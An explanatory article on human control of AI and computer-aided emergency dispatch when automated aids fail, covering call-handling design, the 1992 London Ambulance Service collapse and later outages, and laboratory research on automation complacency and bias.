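# Human control in AI-assisted emergency dispatch when automated aids fail

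## How emergency calls are handled and what AI now does

Emergency dispatch means answering calls for urgent help, deciding what help each call needs and sending it. A caller dials a number such as 911 in the United States or 999 in Britain and reaches a control room. There, a call-taker questions the caller and classifies the emergency, and a dispatcher chooses and sends the responders. Both use computer-aided dispatch (CAD), software that records incidents, tracks vehicles and either helps assign responders or assigns them itself. Control rooms have recently added artificial intelligence (AI) programs that transcribe and translate speech, pick out signs of a life-threatening emergency and answer some callers.

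Any of these automated aids can stop, lose accuracy or give wrong advice while people are still calling. The operators (call-takers, dispatchers and supervisors) then have to carry on with less help or misleading help. How well they manage depends a good deal on how the centre had divided work between people and software before the failure.

### One call from answer to arrival

Suppose a woman calls because her husband has collapsed in the kitchen. The call-taker has to learn where she is, what has happened and whether anything at the scene could hurt her or the crew. The call-taker then chooses a dispatch code, which determines what kind of help is sent and how urgently. *Structured and Standardized Emergency Call Systems from an Automation Research Perspective* (Franke, Elsenbast and Mentler, 2025) describes these steps in German ambulance control rooms and stresses how hard the questioning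 is. Callers are mostly laypeople under stress, and the patient's condition can be anything from a minor ailment to a life-threatening emergency. The call-taker also has to calm callers and guide them through first aid.

The dispatcher takes over the case when the code, priority and location appear on screen, which can happen while the call-taker is still on the phone. The dispatcher picks the ambulance, alerts it, keeps the record and supports the crew on the way. In many centres the CAD system proposes a vehicle, often the closest to the scene, and the dispatcher accepts or rejects it.

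Supervisors rarely make decisions about individual calls. They watch the whole room and step in when a call goes badly or the load becomes too great. Software now directs some of their attention. *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), an overview from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a system in Hamilton County, Tennessee, that alerts supervisors when certain keywords come up in a call so they can listen live. Supervisors in North Central Texas were testing a program that flags a call-taker who has handled several tragic calls in a row.

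The final step is the arrival of the crew, who are usually the first professionals to see the patient. If they find that the code was wrong, they can ask for more help. In Germany, for example, paramedics can call for an emergency physician.

Splitting the work between a call-taker and a dispatcher gives the dispatcher a full view of the area and its vehicles, but some of what the caller said does not reach the dispatcher. Franke and colleagues observe that when the two sit close together, they make up for this by talking across the room, and most software has no adequate substitute. In many of Germany's 232 non-police dispatch centres, the same person takes the call and sends the ambulance.

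### Who chooses the dispatch code

Centres differ in how freely the call-taker may question the caller. They also differ in whether a person or a program picks the code, which matters more for control.

A structured call system gives the call-taker a plan for the conversation, now usually on a screen. The plan often fixes the first questions so that the call-taker can identify a critical case quickly. After that, the call-taker may rephrase questions, leave the plan and follow up on anything unusual. The call-taker weighs the answers and selects the code and priority manually, which takes medical knowledge and skill with people.

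A standardized call system always runs on software. It displays the exact wording of each question, and most questions allow only "yes", "no", "unknown" or "unclear" as an answer. The software generates a dispatch code by following the answers down a decision tree, where every end point is a code. Some versions let the call-taker change the result afterwards, though Franke and colleagues mention only raising the priority, not lowering it.

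Suppose the woman in the kitchen says that her husband is "sort of snoring". In a structured system, the call-taker can ask her to describe the sound, recognise the gasping that often follows cardiac arrest, and choose the matching code. In a standardized system, the call-taker depends on the question tree. If the tree includes a good follow-up question about breathing, the system may well do better than a tired person at the end of a shift. Otherwise, the call-taker has to turn "sort of snoring" into a yes or a no, which determines the code. Standardized systems therefore also involve human judgement, but the record shows only the answer the call-taker clicked. This is why Franke and colleagues doubt that results are as comparable between call-takers as they are meant to be.

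Standardization still has advantages. Two call-takers who follow the script strictly should reach the same code, researchers can test the questions, and the software keeps a time-stamped record that may matter in court. It also allows fine distinctions, with 5,564 codes in one system. Franke and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Luiz and colleagues of 24 German centres that had introduced structured or standardized questioning. The rate at which dispatchers sent emergency physicians fell by more than 10% in ten of them and rose in two. Crews also called for a physician from the scene less often, which suggests better sorting rather than less help for sick people. The study does not show which of the two designs was responsible for these changes. The share of German centres using neither fell from about half in 2018 to about 31% in 2022.

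### Where current tools fit

"AI in dispatch" covers tools that automate very different parts of the work. The usual way to classify them comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which splits a task into four stages based loosely on how people process information. A designer can automate each stage a little, a lot or not at all. The degree of automation is how much of the task the machine does across all four stages.

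| Stage | In dispatch | Current tools |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Hearing the caller and recording what comes in | Noise reduction, transcription, translation, gunshot and wildfire sensors |
| Information analysis | Working out what it means | Keyword alerts, cardiac arrest alerts |
| Decision and action selection | Choosing the code, the priority and the vehicle | Codes from standardized systems, vehicle proposals |
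| Action implementation | Carrying out the choice | Automatic notices to responders, AI voices that send callers on or let them go |

Most of the AI now in use sits in the first two rows. Nashville has run live transcription since June 2024, according to CISA, and New Orleans is among the places with live translation. CISA says the translation tools process calls 70% faster because the call-taker no longer has to bring in an outside interpreter, but it gives no matching figure for errors. Although both tools belong to the same stage, errors matter more in translation because the call-taker is much less likely to catch them. Someone who has heard an English call can notice a wrong word in the transcript, but someone who speaks no Vietnamese can't check a translation from it against the call.

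Alerts fall under analysis. A program matches words in the live transcript against a list, or estimates from the conversation whether a patient's heart has stopped, as in the cardiac arrest alerts that Copenhagen tried. The call-taker still decides how to respond to the alert.

Software was used at the decision stage long before current AI. A standardized call system automates the choice of code almost entirely. Software that proposes vehicles automates less, at least on paper, because no vehicle is sent until the dispatcher accepts the proposal. AI is now being developed to give advice at this stage. APCO International's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* announces a partnership to build the professional association's call protocols into an AI assistant for emergency centres.

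An AI that answers calls runs through all four stages in one conversation. So far, centres have mostly used it on administrative lines. In Jefferson County, Colorado, an assistant was handling up to 40% of such calls by March 2025, and Charleston County, South Carolina, has one named Matthew. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports a similar plan with a phased start. New Orleans uses AI on its emergency number, but only in a limited way. According to OPCD's *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026), the AI asks whether the caller is reporting an already known crash, and any answer but "yes" returns the caller to the queue for a human.

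Franke and colleagues see an argument for automated answering during a surge in calls, since reaching a machine seems better than reaching nobody. But they worry about whether a machine can tell which callers need a person immediately. An agitated voice is an obvious but unreliable clue, because an off-duty firefighter may report a disaster calmly and someone hiding from an attacker may only whisper.

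### How many centres use AI

Carey (2026) reported in *Survey* on 3 December that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. The figure comes from the *State of AI in Public Safety* survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff.

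Who ran the survey and how they recruited respondents are unconfirmed, so the 42% is at best a rough indication for 911 centres as a whole. People interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, and several respondents may work in the same centre. The figure also includes centres that are only "evaluating" AI. These may have no AI tools running, in which case an outage would not affect them.

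Other surveys give different figures because their questions and respondents differ. *AI in Public Safety* (2026), by the software vendor PowerDMS, reports that 22.8% of public safety staff have used AI to support operations. Its 1,975 respondents included police and prison officers as well as emergency communications staff.

Staff shortages are pushing emergency centres to adopt AI. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* reports that, in a 2025 survey of 1,379 people who work in emergency centres, 74% reported open positions and 58% reported difficulty hiring. NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025) explains that NENA, the 911 professionals' association, ran the survey jointly with Carbyne. Carbyne sells AI to emergency centres and supplies the New Orleans tool, so it had a commercial interest in the subject. The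 survey also found that system outages were rising, and a centre that buys AI because it is short of staff will also be short of staff when the AI fails.

### The ironies of automation

The classic account of why things go badly when automation fails predates all of these tools. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about chemical plants and flight decks, where computers ran the process and a person stood by. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one would expect. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, restate her meaning more bluntly as a solution that makes the problem bigger.

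She starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates whatever a computer can do. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that the automation has stopped the operator from practising. Manual skill fades without use, and so does knowledge, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also lose track of the current situation. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has no time for this. A dispatcher would need to know which crew is about to come free and which part of the city has no cover. Dispatchers who have been accepting the system's proposals, rather than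 choosing vehicles themselves, may have to work this out from scratch while calls wait.

Monitoring the computer is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. If a centre installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, it is odd to ask a person to check those decisions, since the person can at most judge whether they look acceptable.

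Franke and colleagues apply this to call-taking. They draw on a survey by Kraus and colleagues (2022), in which German centres named situations that hinder structured and standardized systems, including language barriers, uncooperative callers, calls from professionals, vague symptoms and unusual events. Almost every control room encounters several of these each day. A decision tree has no branch for some of them, so the software can't help and the call-taker must suddenly work unaided on a harder call than the ones before it.

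Training should make up the difference, but Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training. Employers tend to expect the opposite, and part of the appeal of standardized systems is that they may let a centre hire people with less medical expertise. Bainbridge also thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Call-takers are in a similar position when they are trained to read from a script but must use their own judgment once it no longer covers the call.

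Franke and colleagues base the analogy on existing studies and their own experience of control rooms; they did not measure whether call-takers on standardized systems get worse at unusual calls. The work also differs from that in Bainbridge's plants, because a call-taker with a script still talks to frightened people all day. Skill at listening and calming should therefore survive, while skill at weighing symptoms and choosing a code should fade. The problem of vigilance applies far more to a supervisor watching an AI answer calls than to a call-taker with a queue. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of case studies from three domains, concludes that the ironies remained even though systems had become faster and more reliable.

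Franke and colleagues would rather see centres refine structured systems than move to full automation. They also favour adaptive automation, in which the machine's share of the work rises and falls with the workload. This risks mode error, which is acting on a wrong belief about what the automation is currently doing. For example, a dispatcher might assume that a call-taker had checked a code when the software had assigned it without a check because the room was busy.

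### Four ways an aid can fail

A total outage is the most disruptive failure and the easiest to notice. The CAD screens go blank, and dispatchers switch to their fallback, which may be a standby server or paper forms and radio.

Losing a single function is a smaller failure. CAD may still record incidents and show the map but no longer suggest vehicles, so the dispatcher has to choose them by hand. The danger is that someone keeps relying on the missing function. If live translation fails, the call-taker needs to know at once in order to call an interpreter.

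Degraded automation keeps running but performs worse. Transcription makes more mistakes on a bad line, or vehicle positions arrive several minutes late, while the screen looks the same as before. Some callers may be affected more than others. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports on a 2019 Seattle memo warning that AI could introduce bias based on accent, disability or race. A transcription tool with such a bias might work well on average but consistently badly for one group of callers.

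A dispatch system can give a wrong answer with no sign of uncertainty even when it is working properly. For example, the program may propose the ambulance closest to the scene in a straight line when that ambulance is across a river and the bridge is closed. Or a standardized system may assign a low priority because someone recorded a caller's gasping husband as breathing. No alarm sounds because no component has broken. Only evidence from outside the program, such as a dispatcher's knowledge of the roads or what a call-taker hears on the line, can expose the mistake.

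Quieter failures may be more dangerous than their size suggests because, as Bainbridge points out, automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled. She considered gradual decline a flaw in a machine that a person has to monitor, though engineers often consider it a virtue, and wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A silent failure is a failure or loss of quality that the interface does not show. Bainbridge's argument implies that the interface should have a degradation cue, a sign that the automation has become less reliable, lost a function or stopped. Such a cue can help with a lost function or late vehicle positions, which a computer can detect, but not with the closed bridge unless someone has entered the closure into the computer.

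### Formal authority and effective control

In nearly every arrangement described so far, a person may overrule the machine; for example, the dispatcher can reject the proposed ambulance. Formal authority is this recognised right to make or overrule a decision. Effective control is having the information, time, skill and means to use that right.

To reject a proposed ambulance and choose another, a dispatcher has to suspect that the proposal is wrong, which requires some idea of how the program arrived at it. The dispatcher also needs to know where the other vehicles are, a few spare seconds to think, practice in choosing, and a way to enter a different vehicle that the system will accept. If any of these is missing, few dispatchers will reject the proposal, even with a button for it on the screen, and those who do may choose worse than the program did. Of the failures just described, late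 vehicle positions deprive dispatchers of information. A total outage leaves them less time, since every step is slower on paper, and requires skills they may not have used for months.

Responsibility still tends to stay with the person. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) calls it a problematic design choice to turn active controllers into passive monitors, especially when society still holds them responsible for the outcome. Bainbridge had called such a job one of the worst kinds, very boring and very responsible, with no opportunity to acquire or maintain the skills it demands. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. This can be read as indiscipline, but the operators may also have understood that they could take responsibility for the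 plant only if they were still able to run it.

Requiring dispatchers to verify every AI proposal could worsen their performance on a busy night. Bainbridge cites a 1980 experiment in which operators performed worse with computer help because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

Conversely, an operator may know better than the system but lack the authority to act. For example, a call-taker may be sure from a caller's voice that the generated code is too low, but a standardized system may offer no way to raise it. In a small control room, the call-taker can call across to the dispatcher, who still has the authority to send more help. If the dispatcher works on another floor and sees only the code, the call-taker has no way to pass on the warning.

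## London, 1992: computer-only ambulance allocation

At seven in the morning on Monday 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service separated the staff who chose ambulances from the staff who talked to crews by radio, took away their paper records and had them rely on the choices of a new computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system. By the afternoon of the next day, the service had gone back to letting staff choose ambulances, with the same software still running.

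The main account is South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993). Three outsiders wrote it in about three months: the head of South Yorkshire's ambulance service, a computer auditor and a former industrial conciliator. London used the same software in two different ways within a few weeks, so the findings allow a rough comparison of how dispatch worked with and without control room staff able to correct the computer.

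### The paper system and its replacement

London had the largest ambulance service in the world, with 2,000 to 2,500 calls a day, and handled them on paper until 1992. A call-taker wrote the details on a form, found the address in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. A colleague at the other end checked for duplicates and passed the form to the division for the north-east, north-west or south of the city. London split the dispatcher's job between an allocator, who chose the ambulance using a box of forms that recorded each vehicle's location and activity, and someone else, who telephoned the station or had a radio operator call the crew.

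Ambulance allocation was slow, and the service was far short of its response target. Ministers' figures in Hansard (1992) show that ambulances reached 64% of emergency calls within 14 minutes in 1991–92, down from 85% four years earlier. The target was 95%. The true figures were somewhat better, because the total included calls to which the service sent nobody. The managers who took over in 1990 thought a computer was the best way to improve response times.

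The London design went further than any other emergency service in Britain had tried. The call-taker would type in the details and the computer would propose an ambulance. If that ambulance could arrive within 11 minutes, the call-taker would send it. Only the remaining calls would go to an allocator. The computer needed the location of every ambulance, which came from a tracking device in the vehicle, and whether it was free, which came from buttons that crews pressed on a terminal in the cab.

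The inquiry team concluded that the design needed near-perfect information and that the developers had not understood what would happen with anything less. Staff also had to trust the system completely, since regular second-guessing would make it work worse. Managers hoped the system would remove some human discretion by stopping crews and stations from deciding among themselves which vehicle to send.

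### Three ways of working with the same software

The managers planned to switch from paper to full automation in one step on 8 January 1992. The software was not ready, so they introduced it piece by piece. They added printers, which were never part of the design, and for nine months the divisions used varying amounts of the system.

In the months before 26 October, call-takers entered calls on the computer, which also printed each one. Each division had an allocator who worked with a radio operator and a colleague who sent out the orders. The computer could suggest an ambulance, but the three of them could update a vehicle's status by hand and override the suggestion. They often had reason to, because messages from the cabs went missing, particularly at shift changes, when many crews tried to log on at once. Crews sometimes took a different vehicle from the one the computer had chosen.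 The software also did not always find the nearest free ambulance, and until October an error in a formula made it miss every 53rd vehicle in the fleet.

On 26 October the service withdrew most of the means by which staff had coped with these faults.

| | Until 26 October | 26–27 October | 27 October to 4 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the ambulance | Allocators, who could override the computer | The computer; some call-takers could send its choice if it was under 11 minutes away | Staff, after contacting the station nearest the incident |
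| Record of each call | Screen and printout | Screen only | Screen and printout |
| Contact with crews | Allocators worked alongside radio operators | Allocators sat apart from radio operators, and staff kept voice contact to a minimum | Staff could use the radio to clear up misunderstandings |
| Area | Three divisions | One pool for all of London | Three divisions |
| Call-takers | Too few | Too few | Extra staff on each shift |

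The service also rearranged the control room, installed more terminals and assigned separate allocators to emergency calls, doctors' urgent calls and routine patient transport. People who had solved problems together for years now sat apart in unfamiliar places.

According to the inquiry team, no software change in the preceding weeks had a bearing on the collapse, and the computer functioned the same way before and during those two days. It became very slow at times, but it did what its designers intended and did not fail in a technical sense.

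### From wrong data to lost control

Few calls came in early that Monday, and staff kept up with the errors. As the number of incidents rose, the computer had wrong information about more ambulances.

Suppose a crew hands over a patient and presses the button to show that it is free, but the radio signal does not reach that street, so the computer still lists the ambulance as busy. A week earlier, the allocator might have learned from the radio operator that the crew was free and corrected the record. On 26 October the allocator and radio operator no longer worked together, so if someone collapsed around the corner, the computer would propose an ambulance from further away. In other cases the computer sent several ambulances to the same incident.

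Each mistake made further mistakes more likely. When the computer recognised fewer ambulances as free, it had to search over longer distances, which made the calculation slower. When a vehicle's status reports did not follow the expected sequence, the computer put calls that already had an ambulance back on the list of calls awaiting attention. It also generated exception messages for discrepancies that staff had to resolve by hand. Staff could not clear these messages as fast as they arrived. Uncleared messages generated more messages, and the growing queues slowed the whole system.

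Older entries scrolled off the top of the screen, and staff could easily miss them. The inquiry team thought this would have been less likely with a paper system. At one point, new entries appeared so quickly that allocators fell further behind just by trying to keep the old ones in view. Someone also cleared the exception queue to speed up the computer, which probably left more incidents with no ambulance on the way.

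The crews and the public were also part of the feedback loop. Crews arrived late, after needlessly long journeys, and had to face the people who had been waiting. The inquiry team thought that frustration may have led some crews to press the status buttons in the wrong order or take a different vehicle, giving the computer more wrong data. People rang again to ask where their ambulance was, which left fewer call-takers free for new callers, and the average wait for an answer peaked at around ten minutes.

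The collapse caused most of the extra demand on the two days, although managers suggested that the service had simply been busy. Ambulances carried fewer patients on each day than the daily average for October. After the inquiry team adjusted for the unusual number of repeat calls, the number of calls was only 6% above average.

The radio traffic is the best evidence of what staff had been contributing. During the previous month, frustrated crews had talked to the control room so much that they clogged the channels, and some of the computer's orders failed to get through. On 26 October managers told everyone to keep voice contact to a minimum, and more orders got through. But staff had also used those conversations to catch wrong and duplicate allocations. With nobody catching them, more bad orders reached crews too, and the inquiry team judged that this cancelled out the benefit.

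### The crash of 4 November

The control room ran reasonably well for a week after it went back to semi-manual working. Then, shortly after two in the morning on 4 November, the computer slowed down and locked up. Staff restarted their workstations, as the software supplier, Systems Options, had taught them, but this did not help. They could no longer print calls or send orders through the computer. They listened to the voice tapes to make sure they had not lost any calls, took advice from senior managers and switched to paper, telephone and radio.

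A small programming error had caused the crash. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had left in code that used a little of the server's memory each time the system sent out a vehicle and never released it, until none was left. A second server should then have taken over, but Systems Options had set up that fallback only for the paperless system, not for the version with printers that the control room was using. Nobody had tested how a server failure would affect that version.

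The faulty code had been in place since around the middle of October, three weeks before 4 November, so it was already using up memory on 26 and 27 October. The inquiry team attributed the slowness on those days to the queues and the long searches, and did not count the code among the causes. Still, the computer was not in exactly the same condition throughout, even if it worked in the same way.

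The crash was technically the worse failure, since the computer stopped altogether, yet it caused far less disruption than the two days on which the computer kept running. Bainbridge preferred obvious failures like this one to hidden ones. Staff knew at once that they had to take over, and they had spent the past week choosing ambulances with the help of the stations. But the inquiry team attributed the limited disruption to the time of night, when there were few calls, so the crash does not show how the same staff would have managed on paper at noon.

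### How much did the loss of human correction matter?

The inquiry team came close to saying that the service collapsed because people could no longer correct the computer. They wrote that the changes in the control room made it extremely difficult for staff to intervene, so the system rapidly lost track of more and more vehicles. But they also blamed a shortage of call-takers, poor training, overloaded radio channels and a general expectation among staff that the system would fail.

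All of these problems existed before 26 October. They help explain why there was so much to correct, but not why the service collapsed that day. Radio congestion is especially unlikely to have been the trigger, because the computer's orders were getting through better than before.

The shortage of call-takers must also account for some of the ten-minute ring times. The service put extra call-takers on each shift when it went back to semi-manual working, so the recovery had at least two causes. In February 1993, a health minister told the House of Lords that the service was answering 999 calls in six seconds on average (Hansard, 1993). The control room was using paper at the time, so enough call-takers could evidently answer the telephone quickly without a computer. A quick answer did not guarantee a quick ambulance, however, and the minister added that response times remained well below those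 in other big cities.

The effects of poor training are harder to separate from those of the loss of control. Much of the training took place well before the original January deadline, and staff had forgotten a good deal of it by October. Crews and control room staff had also trained separately and did not understand each other's work well. The inquiry team thought inadequate training had significantly affected the control room throughout 1992, especially on 26 and 27 October. Unfamiliarity may therefore have caused some of the trouble, and better-trained staff might have coped for longer. But allocators would still have lacked printouts, a radio operator beside them and the authority to depart from the computer's proposals.

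Managers repeatedly accused crews of deliberately misusing the system. The inquiry team found only circumstantial evidence of this and considered it at most one of many causes. Staff had good reasons to doubt the system. It went into full use with 81 unresolved problem reports, two of them in the service's own category for faults causing severe degradation.

A bigger problem for the inference is that the service changed so much at once. A single pool for all of London might have overwhelmed the allocators even if they had been free to overrule the computer, since the inquirers doubted that people could control such a large fleet without splitting it into divisions. Two days of working in the new way are too few to separate the effect of the pool from that of computer-only allocation. The most likely explanation is a combination of bad data and the loss of the people who had been correcting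 it. With near-perfect data, the computer might have managed without much correction. London had got by with bad data for months while allocators could intervene, though not well. The minister also said that response times had slumped the previous summer.

Other accounts emphasise earlier causes. Dalcher (1999), in *Disaster in London*, stresses the prevailing culture and the financial climate. *The London Ambulance Computer-Aided Despatch System*, a University of St Andrews teaching case for software engineers, partly blames a failure to consider human and organisational factors in the design. Much in the history of the purchase supports both views. Most of the suppliers in talks with the service questioned its deadline, and managers told them it was non-negotiable. The winning consortium bid about £700,000 less than its nearest rival and priced the dispatch software at only £35,000. This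 pressure explains why an unfinished system went into service, and it is compatible with the feedback loop as an explanation of what the system did afterwards.

The inquiry team considered London's paper system inefficient and recommended replacing it in stages over as long as four years. The computer would first give allocators reliable information about vehicles, and later offer them suggestions. Call-takers would send ambulances on the computer's proposal only when everyone had complete confidence in its suggestions. Until then, automation of this part of the work had to be "designed to assist rather than replace the human operators".

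### The reported deaths

Publicity at the time linked the collapse to 20 deaths, and the trade union NUPE asserted that the untested computer had directly led to patients' deaths. Later articles repeated the link to deaths. HMP Global Learning Network's *Computer Crashes Send London Rescuers Back to Pen and Paper*, a reposted press story about a later failure, gives a figure of up to 20. Digital Health's *LAS system crashes again* (2009) mentions delays of up to 11 hours and a reported toll of up to 30. Neither article gives a source for its death toll.

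The inquiry team replied that coroners' courts had considered 26 cases since November 1991, and that no coroner had blamed the ambulance service for a death or concluded that the late arrival of an ambulance caused one. The team asked the media outlets that had run such stories to make this clear.

The delays may still have caused deaths. The 26 cases went back almost a year before the collapse, and the team reported less than four months after it, when some inquests may not have finished. In the same House of Lords debate, Lord Desai cited a newspaper report that the service had given evidence at more than 20 coroners' courts since October. It is also often impossible to tell whether faster help would have saved a patient. No coroner's finding supports the figures of 20 and 30, and the inquiry team, which regarded the question as one for coroners alone, gave no figure of its own.

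### Later crashes

By 2006 London was using a different dispatch system, called CTAK. On 23 and 24 July that year, the terminals in the ambulances stopped working. According to London Ambulance Service's *Meeting of the Trust Board* (2006), staff had to contact crews by radio, which delayed dispatch. The board papers also show that part of the 1992 loop can develop without a computer failure. In that hot and exceptionally busy month, repeat calls asking when an ambulance would arrive made up 21% of the control room's workload. Managers noted that these calls put further stress on call-taking and blamed their number on a shortage of ambulance crews.

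The next month, the whole system crashed nine times in a fortnight, as Digital Health reported in *London Ambulance computer crashes nine times* (2006). Staff wrote down call details, looked up addresses on maps and read the details to crews over the radio. A spokesman admitted that this took slightly longer but called paper a tried and tested system. An anonymous employee quoted by HMP Global Learning Network said allocators had to guess where the ambulances were. Working on paper, allocators could again choose which vehicle to send, but they lacked the information to choose well. At peak times the service also diverted some callers to the police control room, where staff had no medical training.

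CTAK crashed again on a Saturday night in March 2009, from 22:40 until 00:30, and staff went back to paper and radio. The service told Digital Health that it had maintained normal operations, lost no calls and knew of no delays. Newspapers had claimed that as many as 25 patients waited up to an hour. The service denied this, but its own investigation was still in progress.

The service tried to replace CTAK with a new system, CommandPoint, in June 2011, but CommandPoint failed and staff again resorted to pen and paper before returning to CTAK. Digital Health reported that some responses came more than three hours late. *LAS gets CommandPoint live* (Digital Health, 2012) reports that the service then ran three live tests with real emergency calls before switching to CommandPoint in March 2012.

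When the new system crashed on New Year's Day 2017, staff had to work on paper under a much heavier load. The cause resembled that of the failure on 4 November 1992. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) traces the crash to an upgrade 18 months earlier, which had stopped the database from clearing out deleted data properly. Managing that data eventually used up all the system's resources. The crash came shortly after midnight on the busiest night of the year, when the service could expect more than 2,500 calls by six in the morning instead of the usual 700 to 800.

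Staff had received regular training in the paper system, but it could not keep up. Other emergency services answered 494 of the calls. The longest wait for an answer was 24 minutes and 34 seconds, according to BBC News' *IT fault led to new year London ambulance delays, report finds*. Technicians had the computer running again within 90 minutes, but it took another four hours to return to normal because staff had to enter all the paper records while new calls kept coming in.

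One man died after waiting 48 minutes for help. At the inquest, which BBC News covered in *Victor Bede*, an ambulance service manager blamed the delay on the exceptional number of calls and the reliance on paper. The coroner said it was impossible to know whether earlier treatment would have saved the man.

On 26 April 2017 the London Ambulance Service deliberately went back to paper for maintenance. Paper working started overnight, when there were few calls, and continued until 13:30 because the update had not fully worked. The service measured no delays in answering calls or sending ambulances.

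## Laboratory experiments on automation failure

London's ambulance service changed too many things at once in 1992 for anyone to separate their effects. In a laboratory, psychologists can change one feature of an automated aid, make the aid fail at a chosen moment and measure how people cope. Most of these experiments have used students and simulated cockpits or control rooms rather than emergency calls.

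### Missing a failure

The classic experiments on missed failures come from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Participants at a simple flight simulator kept a target centred with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks, and supervised a program that watched four gauges for malfunctions. The program corrected most malfunctions by itself. When it missed one, the failure was silent, because a green "OK" light stayed on and only the gauge's drifting pointer showed that anything was wrong. The participant had ten seconds to notice the drift and press a key.

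An earlier report from the same laboratory, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), gives the details for 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For one group, the program's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for half the group and nine (56.25%) for the other half. For a second group, the program's reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

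From the second block on, people in the variable group caught more of the program's misses, and after 40 minutes they were catching over 80%. The constant group's detection rate stayed low. When the researchers then switched the program off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never matched the variable group.

Surprisingly, people with the 87.5% program and people with the 56.25% program were about equally bad at detecting failures. Participants apparently stopped checking the gauges because the program's reliability was constant, whether it was high or low. They were also busy with other tasks. When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the joystick and fuel tank tasks, participants detected gauge failures very efficiently whether reliability varied or not. Call-takers can rarely focus on one task, because they are listening, typing and calming someone down at the same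 time.

"Complacency" may be an unfair word for some of this. The experimenters had told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but had also warned them that the program was not completely reliable. Neglecting the gauges was partly a sensible way to follow those instructions. A centre that buys a transcription tool so that call-takers can attend to the caller gives its staff much the same instructions.

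### Taking over after a failure

An operator who notices a failure still has to know what to do next. That takes situation awareness, or knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested whether automation reduces it. Their participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. After the expert system failed, participants took longer to make decisions, and the delays went together with low situation awareness. People who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness most likely fell because participants had moved from working out the answer to taking in the program's answer.

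Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, examined how much involvement protects people by comparing ten ways of splitting a task between a person and a computer. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen, with more boxes than anyone could clear. In some trials, the computer handed the whole task back to the student at three random moments, for one minute each time. In others, the experimenters froze the simulation and asked the students what was going on.

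While the automation worked, the students dealt with the most boxes when they made the plan themselves and the computer helped to carry it out. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped to think up the plan. The fuller account, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), also reports that students who had left the computer to carry out the plan recovered less well when it stopped. Automating the choice between options lowered the students' workload and was associated with better situation awareness, which does not fit the idea that every step towards automation makes people less aware.

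Professionals also seem to benefit from staying involved in a partly automated task, at least while the automation works. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* describes a simulation in which twelve professional pilots tracked a course, monitored instruments and attacked targets. The pilots responded faster on the monitoring task when they made the final decision to release a weapon than when the computer did all the targeting.

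Loss of skill is much harder to show in a laboratory. In a separate experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do a task by hand for ten minutes, leave it to the computer for ten minutes and then take it back, four times over. They found no lasting drop in performance when people returned to manual control, but people who practised a task ten minutes earlier have had no time to forget it. The loss of skill that Bainbridge described takes months or years, so an experiment lasting an afternoon is weak evidence about dispatchers who have not chosen an ambulance unaided for months.

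In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors*. They report that people take longer to resume control when they are doing several things at once, and may also take longer when they feel no time pressure, though the latter is unlikely to apply to dispatchers.

### Why wrong advice differs from no advice

When an automated aid stops working, the operator has the same evidence as an unaided person. Wrong advice adds false evidence and can also keep the operator from looking for other evidence. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid without checking enough other evidence.

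*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarises a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots in a simulator had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. With either aid, pilots made more correct decisions than unaided pilots when the aid was right, but did worse than unaided pilots when it was wrong, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended an action.

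Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found the same pattern in simulated military command decisions. They compared an aid that only organised information with three that gave increasing help with the decision. According to Manzey and colleagues, people given wrong advice were less accurate than people working unaided, and accuracy dropped most when the aid named one best option. A CAD system that proposes a single ambulance is an aid of this type.

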